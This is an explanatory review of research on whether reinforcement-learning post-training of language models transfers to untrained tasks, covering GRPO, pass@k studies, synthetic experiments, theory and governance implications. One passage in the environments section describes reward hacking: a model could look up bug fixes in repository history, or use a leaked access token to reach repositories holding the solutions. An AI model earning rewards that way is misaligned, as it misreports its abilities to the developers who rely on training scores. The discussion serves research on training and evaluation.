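# Does reinforcement-learning post-training transfer to unseen tasks? Evidence, and consequences for AI takeoff speed and governance

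## How reinforcement learning post-training works and what counts as transfer

Reinforcement learning (RL) post-training is a late stage of training a large language model. The model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. OpenAI made the method prominent in 2024 with o1, which was trained on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers have since extended it to web search, customer service and office work.

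Reinforcement learning post-training improves a model on the tasks used in training, but it is much less clear whether it also improves the model on tasks that weren't. Researchers call improvement on those other tasks transfer, and they use the word broadly. After training on algebra, for example, it can mean solving a new algebra problem or answering medical questions.

### The stages of training

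Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares how a base model and a post-trained model respond to the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

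Many developers now add a stage called midtraining, which continues next-token prediction on more carefully chosen data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes it as a normal part of building frontier models. The data often include records of models working through tasks with tools, so a model may have trained on many such examples before RL begins.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers written by people or other models. RL needs no example answers, only a way to score the model's outputs. The model learns from its own current outputs, which researchers call on-policy learning. A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute reliably, based for example on a passed test or a matching final answer. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why* that SFT teaches form, while RL with verifiable rewards teaches judgment against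 a program. An older variant of RL, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes its scores from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer.

Post-training is more complicated in practice than the textbook order of SFT and then RL. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages: SFT, one stage each for reasoning, coding and instruction following, three for different kinds of tool use, and finally RLHF. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes nearly the reverse order for its largest model. The team ran RL on five separate copies of the model, one each for search, office-type "knowledge work", tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged the five sets of parameters into one model and finished with SFT on 330 billion tokens. RL took 4.7 days and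 SFT took 8.6. Because a finished model's scores mix the effects of every stage, attributing a gain to RL requires comparing the versions saved just before and just after it.

### One task, one update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most widely used algorithm for reinforcement-learning post-training. GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task. The K2 Team still uses a modified form of it.

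Suppose the task is a mathematics problem, the model makes eight attempts (also called rollouts), and two reach the right answer. The grader gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, for a mean of 0.25. With $k$ successes among $G$ attempts, the standard deviation of the rewards is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} = \frac{\sqrt{2 \times 6}}{8} \approx 0.433$$

GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage:

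$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make every token in the two successful attempts more probable, with weight 1.73, and every token in the six failures less probable, with weight 0.58. Summed over attempts, the successes and failures have equal weight. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation (0.463 here), which makes both weights slightly smaller. If the model used tools, the update skips the text they returned.

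This scoring is imprecise because a successful attempt may contain a wrong turn that the model later corrected, and the wrong turn gets +1.73 along with everything else. The habits that raise the success rate can be distinguished from the rest only over many tasks.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update's direction runs from the average failure towards the average success, and that its strength is exactly $\sigma$. Transfer depends on the direction. If the two successes differed from the six failures because the model checked its arithmetic, the update reinforces checking, which is useful almost anywhere. If they differed because the model recalled one particular theorem, the update reinforces the use of that theorem. The formula doesn't confine the change to the problem at hand, but it doesn't guarantee that the change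 will help on other problems either.

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the parameters do not move. The same happens when all eight succeed. A task that the model solves with probability $p$ produces such a silent group with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model has a 5% success rate on a task, there is a 66% chance that all eight attempts in a group will fail and provide no training signal. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran a small model eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems, and 51.4% of the problems came out all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick estimate 44% for another large collection. One remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to generate extra groups and discard the unanimous ones. Another is to make more attempts. The K2 Team used 128 per task for its tool-use copy, and with that many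 attempts, a task with a 5% success rate almost never produces only failures.

None of these remedies helps with a task whose success rate is truly zero, since more attempts produce only more failures. Such a task can become learnable only if training on other tasks enables the model to succeed occasionally. This does seem to happen. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, and were told that a good training set includes some tasks at 0% because those become learnable after some training steps. This is already a very short-range form of transfer. Koyluoglu cites a run on search questions in which about 20% of the questions went from having all the same result across attempts to having mixed results during training. Some of that must be luck, since a task with a 5% success rate often yields only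 failures by chance, so 20% is better treated as an upper limit on the share that became learnable through training.

### Environments, tasks and graders

An environment consists of the tools, files and any simulated applications the model works with, and the rules by which they respond. A task is one assignment inside an environment, with an instruction and a grader, which is the program or model that scores the attempt. Usage varies a lot, and Barber and Denain found that even people who sell both environments and tasks don't clearly distinguish between them.

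Their coding example is a software repository frozen at a moment when some of its tests fail. The environment supplies an operating system and the tools to read and edit the code. The task is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests. A model may be able to look up the fix in the repository's later history. In a cruder case, an access token that the K2 Team had placed in its environments mistakenly gave access to the team's private repositories, which contained the solutions. Earning the reward this way is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the work the task was meant to require.

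*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a real copy of Microsoft Excel as the environment. Its 5,928 training tasks came from threads on a public Excel forum. Each task includes a user's workbook, an instruction and a reference solution prepared by a coding agent. The grader opens the model's finished workbook, recalculates it and compares the specified cells with the reference. The reward is 1 only if all of them match.

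Much office work has no reference answer to compare with. For its knowledge-work tasks, the K2 Team had a language model check the submitted files against a list of criteria and give partial credit. This extends RL to reports and slides, but the reward is only as good as the model's grading. Building and checking each task costs money with either grading method, so transfer also matters commercially.

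### Five degrees of transfer

Whether RL transfers depends on how far the untrained task is from the training set. The table sorts untrained tasks by this distance, using the example of a model trained on school algebra.

| Degree of transfer | Example | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | Algebra problems absent from the training set | The model learned a method and did not memorise answers |
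| Harder problems | Olympiad algebra | Training can carry a model past the difficulty of the tasks it started with |
| New task types in the same subject | Finding the error in someone else's proof | A few kinds of environment can cover a whole profession |
| New subjects | Medical questions | Progress in mathematics and code brings progress elsewhere, and a test in one subject is informative about others |
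| Tasks that no program can grade | Choosing a research question worth a year's work | Training on checkable tasks is enough for work that rests on judgement |

Models trained with RL routinely succeed on new problems of the same kind, but this is weak evidence in the larger dispute. Forecasts about the speed of AI progress depend mostly on the kinds of transfer in the table's last three rows. Public arguments often conflate the rows, and the vocabulary makes that easy to do. For example, *DeepSeekMath* counted mathematics benchmarks as "out-of-domain" if they were not among the two that supplied its RL data. In the table, that is transfer to new problems, or at most to new task types.

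The K2 Team's merged model rose from 37.8 to 46.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, although none of the five RL copies had specialised in it. The team suggests that merging can enable transfer beyond the abilities it trained directly. But the knowledge-work copy had issued command-line instructions throughout its training, and the reasoning copy had trained partly on programming problems. The gain is respectable, but it is more fairly described as transfer to new task types in a familiar subject.

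Chi and colleagues provide cleaner evidence on transfer at the same distance. They trained on formula and formatting problems from forum users and tested on professional tasks in finance, supply chains, human resources, sales and real estate. The share of test tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 8.4% to 17.2%. It rose from 15.6% to 29.3% on introductory finance tasks but only from 0.5% to 3.2% on human resources tasks, and it stayed at 1.1% on real estate tasks.

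Performance is also harder to measure on tasks that no program can grade, because researchers must rely on human or model judges. Evidence about transfer to these tasks is therefore bound to be more limited.

### The transfer ratio

A simple number helps in comparing results:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{gain on untrained tasks}}{\text{gain on trained tasks}}$$

If training raises a model's score from 40% to 60% on the kind of task it was trained on, and from 30% to 35% on another kind, the ratio of the second gain to the first is 5/20, or 0.25. A ratio of 1 means scores rose as much on the untrained tasks as on the trained ones, and a negative ratio means training made the model worse at the untrained tasks.

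The closest published measure to the ratio above is the Transferability Index in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses relative gains instead of percentage-point gains. Huan, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, with RL on mathematics alone. Its average score rose by 26.2 points on four mathematics tests and by 20.8 points, from 30.2 to 51.0, on four other reasoning tests covering science, coding, planning and medicine (the paper prints 60.0, but the four scores do not average to that). The ratio of percentage-point gains is about 0.80, which looks like strong transfer to new subjects.

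The evidence for transfer looks weaker when the tests are considered separately. The planning test score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall gain. Two other versions of the model, trained with SFT, rose to nearly 70 on the same test. Such large gains under both RL and SFT suggest that the base model was failing to answer in the expected format, and that any post-training would have fixed this. Without the planning test, the ratio still shows transfer but falls to 0.36, less than half its original value.

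The same table shows how a small denominator can inflate the ratio. One of the SFT versions gained under 5 points in mathematics and got worse at both coding and medicine, yet its index for other reasoning is 741%, again because of the planning test. Ceilings also distort the ratio. A model that goes from 92% to 96% on trained tasks and from 40% to 44% on untrained ones has a ratio of 1, even though it halved its errors on the trained tasks and removed only a fifteenth of its errors on the untrained ones. Papers that report the ratio should always report both gains as well.

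How much transfer we measure also depends on the starting point. On a general spreadsheet test, Chi and colleagues' model rose from 12.0% to 23.4%, but better instructions and tools had already brought it to 19.3% before any RL. The 8.8-point gain on professional tasks is 2.1 times the 4.1 points that RL added on the general test, but only 0.77 times the full 11.4-point gain. Which comparison is right depends on whether the model that scored 8.4% already had those tools.

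Contaminated tests are a more serious problem, because a task that the model has in effect seen can be mistaken for an untrained one. Careful teams screen for this. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports gains on four standard mathematics benchmarks after checking that neither their questions nor their answer formats were in its fine-tuning or RL data. Such screening doesn't cover pretraining, during which the base model may have seen well-known benchmarks and partly memorized answers that RL then makes it more likely to produce. It also misses training tasks that closely resemble the test without copying it. Outsiders can look for such tasks in a fully open model's training data, but they can only guess whether a commercial model was trained on them.

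RL also often teaches models to write more before they answer, which can raise their scores. Lambert notes that scores rise steadily with length, roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Attempts by the K2 Team's tool-use copy grew from 10,700 to 18,300 tokens on average, including tool output. A model that has only learned to think longer will improve on many tests at once, which will look like broad transfer. Whether this should count as transfer is partly a matter of taste. Thinking longer is a useful habit, but the model only has to learn it once, and further training on new tasks will not supply it again. A fair comparison gives the versions from before and after RL the same number of tokens. Length cannot explain the spreadsheet result, where accuracy rose while the average response shrank from about 16,000 tokens to 11,000.

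Gains from making fewer invalid tool calls can mislead in the same way. In the K2 Team's knowledge-work training, 32.2% of attempts contained an invalid tool call at the start, and almost none did after 30 steps. About half of the apparent gain in training reward came from avoiding the penalties for these errors. Making well-formed tool calls will help on any task with tools, but it is a shallow skill that the model learns only once.

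A transfer ratio is specific to the base model, training set and choice of tests. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on identical mathematics problems, and their performance moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

### Two possibilities

One extreme is strong transfer, in which practice on checkable tasks would build general habits of planning, checking and persisting, and the ratio would stay high even for new subjects and for work that no program can grade. The other extreme is per-task training, in which a model would gain each ability only after somebody built environments for it, and the ratio would drop towards zero on tasks only slightly different from those in the training set. Lambert calls task generalisation the primary challenge for RL with verifiable rewards, and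 one start-up founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do not transfer as well to other abilities.

The answer may well depend on the degree of transfer in question, but it matters for both the speed of AI progress and regulation. If transfer is strong, a developer with good graders for mathematics and code could improve its models at nearly everything, including AI research, and progress could be very fast. If each task needs its own training, models would improve at each kind of work only once it had its own training environments. For regulators, a modest set of tests can warn of dangerous abilities that nobody trained for if abilities improve together. Otherwise, regulators need to know what a developer trained its model to do.

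## Theory and synthetic experiments: can training add skills the base model lacks?

Researchers disagree about whether RL can create abilities the base model lacked or only sharpens the model, meaning that it makes reliable what the model could already do occasionally. The dispute is more about how far transfer can reach than about whether it happens, since sharpening is compatible with broad transfer. If RL only sharpens, training on mathematics could still improve a model's legal work, but only up to the best legal work the base model already produces on occasion. Anything better would have to come from pretraining or from imitation.

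### What a base model can do in 256 attempts

Rare abilities show up only if a model gets many tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used it to compare models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most of the models were Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each problem the team sampled $n$ answers, counted the $c$ correct ones and computed

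$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one.

With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models easily outperformed the base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them in nearly every comparison. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

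Yue and colleagues tracked the change step by step in one run, training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and holding back 821 similar ones for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
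| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A model can become four times as accurate per attempt yet solve fewer problems in 256 attempts. An invented set of 100 problems reproduces this pattern. In it, the base model has a 16% chance of success per attempt on 60 problems, a 4% chance on 7, and no chance on the other 33. RL raises the 16% chance to 71% and cuts the 4% chance to 0.4%. With a chance $p$ per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 256 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{256}$.

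| Problems | Chance per attempt before RL | Expected number solved in 256 attempts | Chance per attempt after RL | Expected number solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 60.0 | 71% | 60.0 |
| 7 | 4% | 7.0 | 0.4% | 4.5 |
| 33 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All 100 | 9.9% (pass@1) | 67.0 (pass@256) | 42.6% (pass@1) | 64.5 (pass@256) |

The base model was already certain to solve the 60 common problems within 256 attempts, so RL's large improvement on them does not raise pass@256. Pass@256 changes only because of the loss on the 7 rare problems. In this example, the two models' pass@k curves cross at about 17 attempts.

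The rare successes can become rarer even if training never penalizes them directly. At a 4% success rate, most groups of eight attempts fail entirely, so the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, updates from the 60 more common problems make the approaches that work there more likely on every problem, which is negative transfer to the problems that need a different approach.

Transfer in the measured run also fell as training continued. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose by 16.2 points on the training problems and 14.9 on the held-back ones, a transfer ratio of 0.92. In the next 300 steps, it rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the held-back ones, a ratio of 0.20. By then, at 128 problems per step, the model had been trained on each of the 2,000 problems about 29 times, and much of the late gain was probably memorisation. A developer who watched only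 the training score would have missed the drop in transfer, because that score rose by about the same amount in both phases.

Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's pass@256, since a wrong derivation sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The base model had produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 it solved. The curves also crossed in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the RL-trained model solved. On a subset of a programming benchmark, the RL-trained model solved 20 problems, one of which the base model had not solved.

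This is good evidence that ordinary RL on familiar kinds of problem mostly sharpens skills the base model already has. But a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts has a skill only in a weak sense. That success rate can be enough in mathematics, where a checker can pick out the right answer, but not for an agent whose failed attempts can do lasting damage, such as deleting the wrong file.

Sharpening can also look like a new ability when pass@k is measured on a long task as a whole. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and the base model gets each step right 70% of the time, independently. It completes the task less than once in a million attempts ($0.7^{40}$), so its pass@256 is practically zero. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model completes the task 67% of the time, although RL has only sharpened steps the base model could already do.

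### Longer training and outside help

One reply is that typical RL runs are too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide mix of tasks. They penalised it for drifting from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy with a more recent one. The trained model beat its base model whether the models got few or many attempts per problem, including on some tasks where the base model failed every attempt.

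Training length alone can't explain the difference, because pass@256 kept falling throughout the run in the table above. A drift penalty doesn't seem to explain it either. When Yue and colleagues added one, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. The variety of tasks and the resets are likelier causes. Variety matters because a wide mix contains more tasks that pretraining covered poorly, where the base model has more left to learn.

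Another response is to accept the result and add a small amount of teaching. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) began with the problem that GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find the limit of a model's ability. They then picked 10 problems that the model solved only after dozens of attempts and 10 just beyond its reach, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20. After that they ran ordinary RL, and they repeated the cycle three times.

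Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the taught version gained 9.8 points over the base models. The new ability may well have come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model raises pass@k at every k. Even so, it took only a few dozen worked examples to get past the limit. If this holds at larger scale, a developer could use a handful of demonstrations to get a model started on a new kind of task, then improve it with RL alone.

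### Experiments with a known training history

All of these studies are limited because nobody knows exactly what the base models saw in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoided this problem by training tiny models, with 100 million parameters, from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems.

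Each problem starts as a graph in which every quantity depends on earlier ones. A template then turns the graph into a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. An answer counts as correct only if every intermediate step matches the graph, which rules out lucky guesses.

In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The team then ran RL separately on four ranges of difficulty and measured pass@128. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 both at that level and at 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The largest gains reached 42%. The gains disappeared when the RL problems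 were much too hard.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two camps studied different kinds of tasks. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and programming benchmarks well, so RL can add little there except reliability. New ability appears on tasks just beyond what the model can already do, which the team calls its "edge of competence". The gain at 15 to 20 operations is real transfer to harder problems (the second row of the table of degrees in the previous section), although those problems use the same arithmetic in longer chains.

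The second experiment is closer to transfer between subjects. The pretraining data included one story setting at every difficulty and varying amounts of a second setting, which appeared only in the simplest two-operation problems. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model's skill did not transfer to it during RL. At 1%, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

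Half of the RL problems were in the second setting, so the models failed to learn it even with direct practice, which is worse than failing to transfer. The experiment varied only the setting's share of the pretraining data, so it can't show whether the 1% threshold is a share or an absolute amount. If it is a share, RL would fail in much of the economy, because few professions make up 1% of a frontier model's pretraining text. If it is an absolute amount, roughly 100 million tokens in this experiment, frontier models passed it long ago for most written subjects, including many professions.

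Midtraining also helped. With the same total compute, a model given midtraining and then RL did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than one given RL alone. Some of the generalization that seems to come from RL may therefore come from the data developers add just before it.

### Combining skills the model already has

Most demanding work combines familiar skills, so a model that learned to combine them would gain abilities without learning any new component. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They taught a model a set of invented functions, then ran RL on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model improved on chains longer than any in its RL training. The chaining skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations.

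*OMEGA* (2025) reports less encouraging results from RL on pairs of mathematical skills, where training included no problems that needed both skills. Accuracy on the separate skills often passed 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed on problems that combined them. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

This conflict probably arises mostly because Yuan and colleagues trained on combinations of skills, while the *OMEGA* models were trained on each skill alone. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills too, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next.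 Adding two-part problems to RL raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion.

It is still disputed whether RL can start this process by itself. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on chains of small arithmetic problems over a finite number system. When supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The dispute may not matter much for frontier models, because their pretraining and midtraining data contain plenty of multi-step work.

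These results help estimate how many training environments developers need. A hundred skills make 9,900 ordered pairs, and nobody will build an environment for each. If a model has to practise only a few of these pairs, developers can build a manageable number of environments. The evidence favours this possibility, though so far mostly for tasks in which one step produces a clean output that the next step uses.

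The skill also generalises unevenly. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The models improved on larger sets of numbers and forms of expression that they had not seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) first, and remained weak on expressions more deeply nested on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

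Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested whether models that get better at combining known parts have gained a new ability or just select better among what they could already do. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks that test new combinations of known parts, then trained them further with RL. One benchmark, SCAN, requires models to turn commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into sequences of actions. In its length test, models train on short sequences and are tested on long ones.

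RL did better than supervised fine-tuning alone on all four benchmarks. On the SCAN length test, RL with a reward that gave partial credit for the right parts and the right structure raised Llama's one-attempt score from 11.0% to 23.9%. But the fine-tuned model already scored 23.8% with ten attempts, and RL raised that only to 24.4%. On a benchmark of database queries, RL raised the one-attempt score from 77.9% to 83.4%, but the ten-attempt score only from 83.3% to 83.6%. On both benchmarks, the model scored about as well with one attempt after RL as with ten attempts before it, and RL added almost no new ability.

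The result fits Zhang and colleagues' account, since the RL stage here used kinds of combination that fine-tuning had already covered. Fu and Liu also found why selection improved. When the fine-tuned models made errors, they tended to reproduce fragments common in the training data, and RL weakened this tendency.

### The base-model barrier

The experiments suggest that RL needs at least occasional successes to learn from. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a version of this for a simplified model. Each prompt has one correct response, a sequence of $N$ tokens chosen from a vocabulary of $k$. The reward is 1 if the entire response is correct and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed internal features, and some choice of that layer's weights separates right tokens from wrong ones by at least a margin $\gamma$.

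Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the base model gives the correct response. For prompts with that probability, a variant of the standard RL update can bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ with a number of graded attempts of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. If the base model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, $1/\alpha$ is 100 and training is cheap. If the base model does no better than random typing, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$ and the cost grows exponentially with the length of the answer. With 32 possible tokens and 128 positions, $1/\alpha$ is a number with 193 digits.

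Average error over all prompts depends on the prompts where $\alpha$ is lowest. To get it below 5%, for instance, RL needs a workable $\alpha$ on all but about 5% of prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm using the base model and whole-answer grades can avoid this requirement in the worst case. They also prove that no method of pretraining on a modest number of examples can guarantee a better starting point.

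When every token is graded, the learner can search for one correct token at a time, so the exponential term $k^N$ becomes $Nk$, which is 4,096 in the example. In a simulation of that size, the base model gave the correct answer a probability below $10^{-12}$ on 4 of 32 kinds of prompt. After 4,000 training steps, the probability on these four was still near zero with whole-answer grades but had risen with token-by-token grades. Partial credit can therefore make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable, as well as speed up training.

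A worst-case theorem proves that some hard set of problems exists, but not how common such problems are. Real tasks differ from the theorem's in ways that mostly make learning easier. A mathematics problem has a vast number of acceptable written solutions, so $\alpha$ adds up over all of them. Real RL also changes a model's internal features, which the theorem holds fixed.

The most important difference between the worst case and practice is transfer. A worst case can consist of prompts whose answers carry no information about one another, so training on some cannot help with the rest. In practice, training on easier problems can raise $\alpha$ on harder ones. If $\alpha$ rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the main computational requirement falls by a factor of 10,000. The harder problems in Zhang and colleagues' experiment became solvable in this way, and apparently the 0%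 tasks that developers described to Barber and Denain do too. The barrier is best understood as the computation needed to learn a new skill when nothing transfers to it.

### Why gains might spread

RL learns from the model's own answers, which tends to keep the trained model close to the base model. The size of the smallest possible change is easy to calculate. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. Of all the models that always answer it correctly, the closest to the base model is the one that drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their old proportions. Its distance from the base model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is

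$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log \frac{1}{p}$$

At $p$ = 0.25 this is 1.39. Imitating someone else's solutions can move the model much further for the same accuracy, because those solutions may use wording and methods that the base model would almost never produce.

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that RL on a model's own outputs favours solutions near this minimum. They found that the KL divergence measured on the new task predicts how much a model's other abilities decline, and that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task. This helps to explain why RL-trained models usually keep their skills in other subjects better than fine-tuned ones, but it doesn't explain why those skills would improve, which transfer requires.

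For RL on one task to improve performance on others, it has to strengthen something that those tasks also use. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for this inside two Qwen models. They trained each model on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with RL and once to imitate a larger model's solutions. They then used a sparse crosscoder, which breaks the internal activity of several models into one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Imitation created many features that the base model lacked. RL created few and mostly changed the strength of features the base model already had, which is consistent with the argument from closeness.

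The team next took five sets of general-knowledge and science questions and kept only the items that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong. They looked for features that were more active in the RL model on these items in all five sets, and found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Switching these features off made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the items. Turning them up in the base models, without any training, made those models answer 13% to 56% of them correctly.

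The same features also affected performance on two tests that were not used to select them. Switching them off made the RL models lose about 24% of the selected items on LogiQA, a test of logic, and 12% to 18% on PIQA, a test of everyday physics. Turning them up made the base models gain 23% to 24% on LogiQA and 28% to 33% on PIQA. Taken at face value, this is direct evidence that the base model already has the knowledge, and that RL on mathematics strengthens a few features that help it use that knowledge in any domain.

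The selection of items weakens the evidence. The items were selected so that the base models scored zero on them, which means anything that scrambled the models' answers would have raised their scores. Random answers would score 25% on LogiQA, which has four options per question, and 50% on PIQA, which has two. The gains on the unseen tests are no larger than that. Some gains on the original five sets do exceed chance, including the 56% on four-option science questions, but the features came from those same five sets. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features, so the results on unseen tests are only suggestive.

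### Why gains might stay where they are

If RL works mainly by strengthening behaviour that the model already has, transfer depends on what that behaviour does in other settings. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model in which the strengthened behaviour does harm in another setting. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice science questions, then fine-tuned a small Gemma model on a mixture of two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model picked each character about half the time.

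Next they ran RL only on questions with label A and rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A but fell from 40% to zero under label B, on the same questions. The model had kept its knowledge, since its score under label A nearly matched the original Gemma model's 65%. It failed under label B because RL had selected Alice, who refuses under that label.

A short calculation shows why nothing in the training corrects this. Suppose the model mixes fixed behaviours with weights $w_i$, and behaviour $i$ earns an average reward $r_i$ on the training tasks. If training adjusts only the weights, through scores $\eta_i$ with $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, the scores change at the rate

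$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Behaviours that earn more than average grow, and in the end only the best-paid ones remain. What a behaviour does outside the training tasks appears nowhere in the formula.

The same formula can produce excellent transfer if the most rewarded behaviour is a habit that the model applies in every setting, such as careful checking. The outcome depends on which behaviours pretraining and fine-tuning have linked, and a developer can't tell that from the training scores.

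Barzdukas and colleagues planted the link between label and character themselves and describe the set-up as deliberately artificial. The pattern still held after several changes, including using a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and replacing the labels with two different question sets. It is unknown how often such links form without anyone planting them. A milder link could plausibly lead a model to test its code when a task looks like a graded exercise but not when it looks like a casual request.

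In another version, the labels were years, and the team built the mixture to resist repeated training. RL on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks but left it weak on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. A further round on the 2026 tasks fixed that weakness for 2026 only. A developer who kept retraining such a model on the latest tasks would see scores rise every time, but the model would still be weak on the next year's tasks.

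## Experiments that train on one subject and test on others

Experiments on invented tasks can show how transfer might succeed or fail, but developers need to know whether RL on mathematics improves a model's work in law or medicine. Several studies have trained models on one real subject and tested them on others, and their main conclusions conflict. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the models could do before RL and in how closely the test tasks resembled the training tasks.

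### Released models against their base models

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly released RL-trained models with the models they started from. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their developers had disclosed the RL data. The 16 tests covered mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which included two medical tests, one legal test, one financial test and one on judging whether a table supports a statement.

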